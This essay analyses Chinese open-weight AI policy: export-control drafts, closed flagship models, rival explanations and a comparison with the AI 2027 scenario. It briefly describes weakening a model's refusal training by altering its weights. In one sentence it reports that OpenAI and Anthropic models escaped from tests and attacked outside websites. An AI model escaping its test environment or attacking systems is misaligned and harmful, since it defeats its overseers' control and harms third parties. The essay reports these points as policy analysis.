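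Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests. This training doesn't remove the underlying ability, so a user who can change the weights can weaken the refusals. Anthropic's researchers did this with GLM-5.3 and found that the altered model could still do most of its normal work. The two weeks Z.ai spent strengthening the safeguards therefore gave only limited protection against a skilled user.

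The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* explains that removing material before training is harder to undo, because the model never learns the skill and users have nothing to unlock. Someone would have to train the model on the missing material, which takes suitable data, expertise and, for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, a lot of expensive hardware. These requirements stop most casual misuse but would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group.

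K3.1 Pro's score of 81.0% suggests that the filtering left most of the ability in place. One reason is that much of what an attacker needs to know is general programming, and Moonshot kept the general programming data. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, so the filtering affected only the later stages of training, and the model probably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing attack material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no current method could eliminate the risk. Removing it from new models also does not affect Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public.

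### Export rules, incidents or caution

The limits resemble the October draft, which treats AI that writes malicious code more strictly than AI that helps find flaws. Tencent likewise removed attack material but kept material on repairing flaws. Ding and Anderson's opening sentence places the companies' changes after the proposed ban, so a reader could easily infer that the ban caused them.

The timing makes a direct response to the published draft unlikely. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro a week after the draft appeared, and no company could filter its data, train a model of that size and test it in a week. Tencent had 19 days before Hy4 came out, also very little time to change the training data. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 two months before the draft appeared.

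Officials could still have influenced Moonshot and Tencent during the consultations that preceded the draft, and the companies may have known in advance what it would ban. But if Moonshot's main aim had been to avoid the ban, it would have had reason to remove more than it did, since K3.1 Pro is still better at exploiting flaws than K3 was.

Incidents are a more convincing explanation in Moonshot's case. In July, two governments found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot changed how it trained the next version. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outside websites. In October, CrowdStrike, an American security company, said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. That report came too late to affect the training of K3.1 Pro or Hy4, but it probably made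 their developers more eager to advertise their precautions.

The companies' own caution is hard to separate from these incidents. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". American companies, which were under no pressure from Chinese export rules, had already restricted their most capable cyber models. Foreign business customers are also more likely to use a Chinese model if its maker can show it took precautions.

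Charles Li, chief analyst at the cybersecurity organization TeamT5, thinks instead that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as strategic assets that call for tighter export controls. That would be a good reason to keep a strong hacking model inside China, but not to build a weaker one. If Li is right, officials should want labs to develop the full abilities and release only a reduced version.

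Moonshot and Tencent most likely acted mainly on their own judgment after a summer of incidents, with the coming export rules as another reason. For Z.ai, the model's unexpectedly fast progress in finding flaws is probably enough to explain the review.

These voluntary limits may become mandatory. In early November the NDRC said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and one of its officials said China intended to build security measures into the development process. The statement came after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro and at about the same time as Tencent's release, so it does not explain what either company did. But if the standards require laboratories to remove attack material, open models will have government-required limits built in, which is one of the signs of state control that Webster told readers in July to watch for.

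## Rival explanations and what each predicts

Four explanations could account for the mix of closed flagship models, travel controls and draft export rules. Chinese companies may be closing models to make money. The state may want open models but also the power to stop the most capable ones. It may be copying American controls to gain something to bargain with. Or it may be building a closed national champion of the kind imagined in *AI 2027*. More than one can be true, since a company may close a model for money while officials write export rules for other reasons. But the four explanations predict different developments through the end of 2028.

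### Companies close models to earn money

Training a leading model is expensive, and once its weights are public, other companies can sell access to it. Thorbecke (2026) argued in April that Alibaba was trying to offset its costs, and that charging for closed models let it escape the industry's price war. Also in April, ChinaTalk concluded that Chinese labs could not afford to keep training expensive models and giving them away, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a July 2026 commentary from an Australian think tank.

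Disputes inside the companies support this view. Chinese media described one at Alibaba in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to release weights in full and management cared more about API revenue. Cheung and Wang (2026) add in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's technology chief. At Moonshot, technicians told The Strategist that the research team favored open models, while the marketing team preferred closed ones for their stronger revenue.

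Money can also explain why companies open models. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, said publishing brought fame and some paying customers. He also said a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Companies therefore have a business reason to publish while they are little known and to stop once they are well known and have their own data centers.

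Alibaba's motive for promising to open Qwen3.8-Max is disputed. It made the promise on 19 July, two days after Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, and The Strategist calls the speech the likely cause. But Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the timing is equally consistent with a response to a competitor.

If money is the main reason for closures, they should follow business conditions. Alibaba would keep its flagship closed most of the time, DeepSeek might close its own after its planned stock market listing in 2027, and newcomers would publish to attract attention. The two-trillion-parameter threshold would make little difference to what companies release. But commercial motives cannot explain the travel approvals or the order against Meta, so the state must have had its own reasons for those.

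### The state keeps openness but reserves a veto

Cheung and Wang made the fullest case for this explanation in August, two months before the draft export controls. They argue that Beijing supports open weights partly for security reasons. Government offices, banks and the military can run a downloaded model offline and adapt it to classified data, and no foreign provider can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can tune their processors to a published model. Countries that adopt Chinese models may also accept Chinese technical standards, which the law professor Zhang Huibin calls "using technology to carry rules".

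Offline use is a weaker reason to publish the weights, because a Chinese ministry could get them privately from a Chinese company. The other benefits depend on publication. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, add two more benefits, geopolitical prestige and the chance to undermine American labs' revenue.

The state would have little reason to use its veto while Chinese models trail American ones. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the hardware to do serious harm with the largest models, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has better models. Webster points out that the country in second place can expect dangers to appear first in the leader's models. Officials would then have time to block a Chinese release or allow it with specific safeguards. Both arguments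 fail once a Chinese model takes the lead, so a veto should become more likely as Chinese models improve.

An accident could lead the government to act sooner. Webster thinks even a laboratory demonstration that a model had helped someone develop a dangerous pathogen might persuade leaders to act. He thinks they could require companies to remove dangerous material from the training data instead of banning open weights. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar, has proposed going further by listing models that companies may not publish because the weights could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

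If this explanation is right, labs would still release most large open models, but officials would delay, alter or refuse a few of the most capable. Colville told the South China Morning Post that compliance requirements could also delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese labs and global cloud providers, as Shivam reports.

Outside observers cannot tell whether MOFCOM has no veto or has one it has not used. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within days, which would also have happened if MOFCOM only wanted to collect information.

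### The state mirrors American controls and gathers bargaining power

Several details of the draft have American counterparts. Its computing threshold is the one President Biden used in 2023. Trivium China reports that officials also discussed barring companies outside China from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The United States has long used its rules to keep foreign factories from making advanced chips for Chinese customers.

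No author clearly treats this explanation as complete, but ChinaTalk comes close. It describes the export catalogue as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", a list of things other countries need from China. Such a control is useful even if the ministry never refuses a license, because negotiators can offer to relax it or threaten to enforce it. According to Thorbecke, those with the most to lose are start-ups and research institutions around the world that chose Chinese models as an alternative to American ones.

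Open models give China little leverage over the United States. American labs have stronger models, and China cannot withhold published weights from one country while leaving them available to the rest. MOFCOM would have more leverage from access it can grant or refuse customer by customer, such as private licenses for weights.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote use of advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. American suppliers now need permission to sell chips to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, with a limit roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" in reply. The American rule offers a test of whether China is mirroring the United States. The Chinese draft doesn't control remote use of models,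 but if China is mirroring US policy, the final version or a later rule might restrict foreign access through APIs too.

The rules should tighten when relations with Washington worsen and loosen when they improve. License refusals would cluster around trade disputes and fall mainly on American customers, and officials might suspend the controls as part of a deal. The timing of negotiations would matter more than a model's dangerous capabilities.

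### The state is moving toward a closed national champion

The best argument for this explanation is the shortage of chips. According to an online account cited by Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang also report that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. With a small supply of chips divided among many competitors, none can train a model on the American scale. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, so five labs capable of a run that size would need to combine their resources to reach 10^26.

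Visiting a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, Xi said China should make full use of its ability to concentrate resources on major projects, according to the Greek news site Enikos, which summarized a New York Times article. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, is a top priority of an "increasingly centralized technology planning apparatus". Of the named sources, Johnson comes closest to this explanation, although the state can plan research goals centrally without merging private companies.

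The Times article differs from Johnson's account in describing a leadership more interested in putting AI into factories, hospitals and schools than in building general intelligence. Many competing suppliers would serve the first goal better than a single secret project would.

Other writers also describe an industry that is far from merging. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls domestic competition brutal, and *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the term "managed pluralism". In October, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry had joined the race, and compared them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

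If the government wanted a national champion, it would have to choose one lab, then move chips and staff to it from rival labs. The chosen lab would stop openly releasing its best models, because doing so would share the results of the state's investment with everyone.

### Where the predictions differ

| What to look for by the end of 2028 | Companies want revenue | State wants a veto | State wants bargaining power | State wants a champion |
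|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights above 2 trillion parameters | Continue where publishing pays | Continue, with a few exceptions | Continue, with interruptions during disputes | Stop |
| Refused licenses for open releases | Almost none | A few, for the most capable models | Some, during disputes | Several, until labs stop applying |
| Closed flagships | More, mainly at companies with cloud businesses | More, among the most capable models | Little change | Nearly all |
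| Pooled computing power | Only through ordinary contracts | None by order | None by order | Yes, by order |
| Shared algorithms | Through published papers and models | Mostly through published papers and models | Mostly through published papers and models | Privately, among chosen labs |
| Merged labs | Only ordinary takeovers | None by order | None by order | Yes, by order |

If more labs kept their flagship models closed, that would fit three of the four explanations, so it would do little to distinguish between them. Pooled chips or merged labs would be much stronger evidence of a national champion, but only if the state had ordered the change, because a price war could also force a struggling lab to sell itself to a rival.

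Timing and targets distinguish the veto from bargaining. If officials refuse a license after a model shows dangerous capabilities in testing, they are probably worried about the model, but if they refuse one in the week after new American sanctions and approve it after a summit, they are probably bargaining.

### *AI 2027* compared with events

The scenario's China storyline starts in mid-2026, so its first steps should already be visible if it is on schedule.

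**State direction of a lead company.** In the scenario, the government builds its effort around DeepCent. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate for that role, and officials have pressed it to use Huawei chips and bought into its funding rounds. But Liang keeps voting control, and DeepSeek is not clearly in the lead, since Moonshot and Alibaba both have larger models. The state has influence over several strong companies and has not picked one.

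**Pooled chips.** In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AI 2027, almost half of China's AI computing power is working for the DeepCent collective by mid-2026, and over 80% of new chips go to one site. No report of such pooling has emerged. The government near Beijing that hosted Xi gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars, but the park houses hundreds of companies, so this spreads computing power out instead of concentrating it. The scenario may also overestimate China's total computing power, which it puts at about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Liang's figure of 5% of the American total would be less than 5% of the world's.

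A small shared cluster could stay secret, but diverting most of the country's new chips would be very hard to hide, because Alibaba, Tencent and other companies would run short and their customers would notice.

**Shared research.** The scenario's first step is a mechanism for companies to share information. The closest real event came on 20 October 2026, when China launched the state-owned National Data Group, which will bring together data from different regions and industries. State telecommunications and power companies back it, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. A vice-premier attended the launch and called it a strategic decision made at the highest level, but the Russian technology site iXBT notes that the company's projects and rules for access are not yet public. These reports mention no requirement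 for AI labs to hand over their own training data or methods.

The labs already publish many of their algorithms, and each can study the others' architectures and weights. This gives China some of the benefit of the fictional collective without a merger. Closing the models would end this sharing unless the state created a private replacement.

**Secured sites.** Of the scenario's markers, this one is closest to reality, though only in a mild form. No known site resembles the scenario's guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant, where researchers would eventually live and work. The travel approvals and the passports held at High-Flyer serve part of the same purpose by making it harder for experts to leave China. But the engineers still live at home, work for competing companies and can change jobs within the country.

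**Weights withheld.** The scenario's mid-2026 chapter does not mention an end to Chinese open releases, but a secret state collective would be very unlikely to publish its best model. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, while Moonshot released the weights of the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro the same month. One closed flagship among several open ones is not enough to match the scenario.

The scenario's makers have not yet graded this part of it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) covers only 2025 and gives no grade for the China forecasts. None of the project's post titles up to 2 October suggests a later grading. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the scenario's timelines, considered China in its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026). The update found China "noticeably absent" from the past year's events and took this as a reason to expect a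 smaller Chinese role, but allowed that the public might not know what China was doing.

The events in the scenario could also happen later than predicted. The February grading found that measurable AI progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If politics slowed by the same factor, the start of nationalization would move from mid-2026 to about March 2027, and the merger of the best researchers from mid-2027 to about September 2028. The 65% figure is based on measures such as computing power and test scores, so it is a rough guide to government decisions at best, but it does suggest when to check the predictions. If there is no sign of state-ordered sharing by late 2027, delay will be a weak explanation.

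### Published forecasts

Most published predictions about Chinese open weights include no probability, so they are hard to grade. In April, Thorbecke expected China's open systems to dominate for years even as business models changed, and called DeepSeek's next release the real test. DeepSeek passed that test later that month by publishing V4. In her October column, Thorbecke made a weaker and more lasting claim, that Beijing was showing it could stop the flow of open models, though it was not doing so.

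In his July newsletter, Webster told readers to watch for closed-only releases from labs that used to publish their top products, and for government-required limits in open models. Qwen4-Max is a weak example of a closed-only release. Nobody has yet reported a government-required limit. Moonshot and Tencent reduced their models' hacking abilities, but apparently did so voluntarily. A published standard requiring such reductions, or a company's statement that officials had demanded them, would be clear evidence of a government requirement.

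The Strategist predicted a mixture of open and closed models, and that has been the pattern in 2026. The prediction was fairly safe, since ByteDance was already closed and DeepSeek open. In August, Jason Hsu made a riskier claim for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, writing that China's generosity "was always temporary". He attributed that generosity to the government, although the companies published the models and had their own reasons. His forecast has no deadline, so continued open releases cannot refute it.

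The same month, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the best closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones in capability, and he expected the gap to last. If he is right, the argument that China can safely publish because it is behind will hold for some time.

The most precise forecast is for an event that could trigger a veto, the arrival of an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave an average date of 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028. Whether such a model already exists depends on how capability is measured. In Anthropic's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 produced nearly as many complete attacks as Mythos Preview. Moonshot then published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than GLM-5.3 on a test of hacking ability. If Chinese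 officials had planned to block open models at about that level, they had a good opportunity to do so and did not use it.

There is no known public forecasting question on whether China will restrict open weights. A useful one would be whether MOFCOM will refuse an export license for an open release by a stated date, with the evidence that counts as a refusal defined in advance.

Webster also doubts the assumption behind many of these forecasts. He recalls a professor who compared American scholars' long wait for China to become a democracy to waiting for Godot. People who keep asking when China will close its models may likewise be waiting for something their theory predicts but Chinese politics gives them no reason to expect.

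### How far one event should change the estimate

Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the event if one explanation is true, divided by its chance if the other is true, so an event with a ratio of 1 favors neither explanation.

The table works through two events, the closed launch of Qwen4-Max and a reported refusal to license an open release by the end of 2028. Every number is illustrative. For simplicity, both calculations assume that exactly one explanation is the main driver, and both start from the same beliefs.

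| Main driver | Starting belief | Chance of a closed Qwen4-Max | Belief after the launch | Chance of a reported refusal | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40% | 60% | 39% | 2% | 4% |
| Veto | 30% | 60% | 29% | 30% | 48% |
| Bargaining power | 20% | 60% | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| National champion | 10% | 80% | 13% | 50% | 27% |

The closed launch hardly changes the probabilities of the rival explanations. Alibaba had usually kept its Max models closed, so a closed Qwen4-Max was likely whichever explanation was true. Its probability was 60% under both the veto and revenue explanations, so the odds of veto to revenue stay at 3 to 4. The national champion explanation gains only three percentage points.

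A refusal would change the odds much more. It is 15 times as likely under the veto explanation as under the revenue explanation, because a government that left the choice to companies would have no reason to refuse. The odds of veto against revenue would rise from 3:4 to about 11:1. The national champion explanation would also become more likely, but in this example it would still be less likely than the veto, which started higher.

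Two years without a refusal would be much weaker evidence, because the state could hold a veto without needing to use it, and a lab that was refused might keep quiet. On the same numbers, the probability of the revenue explanation would rise only from 40% to 48%, and that of the veto explanation would fall from 30% to 26%.

A single story from unnamed sources is much weaker evidence than a refusal that the company or the ministry confirms, because the story may be false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a report of a refusal appears when none took place. A report would then have a 37% chance of appearing under the veto explanation and about a 12% chance under the revenue explanation, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 15 to about 3.
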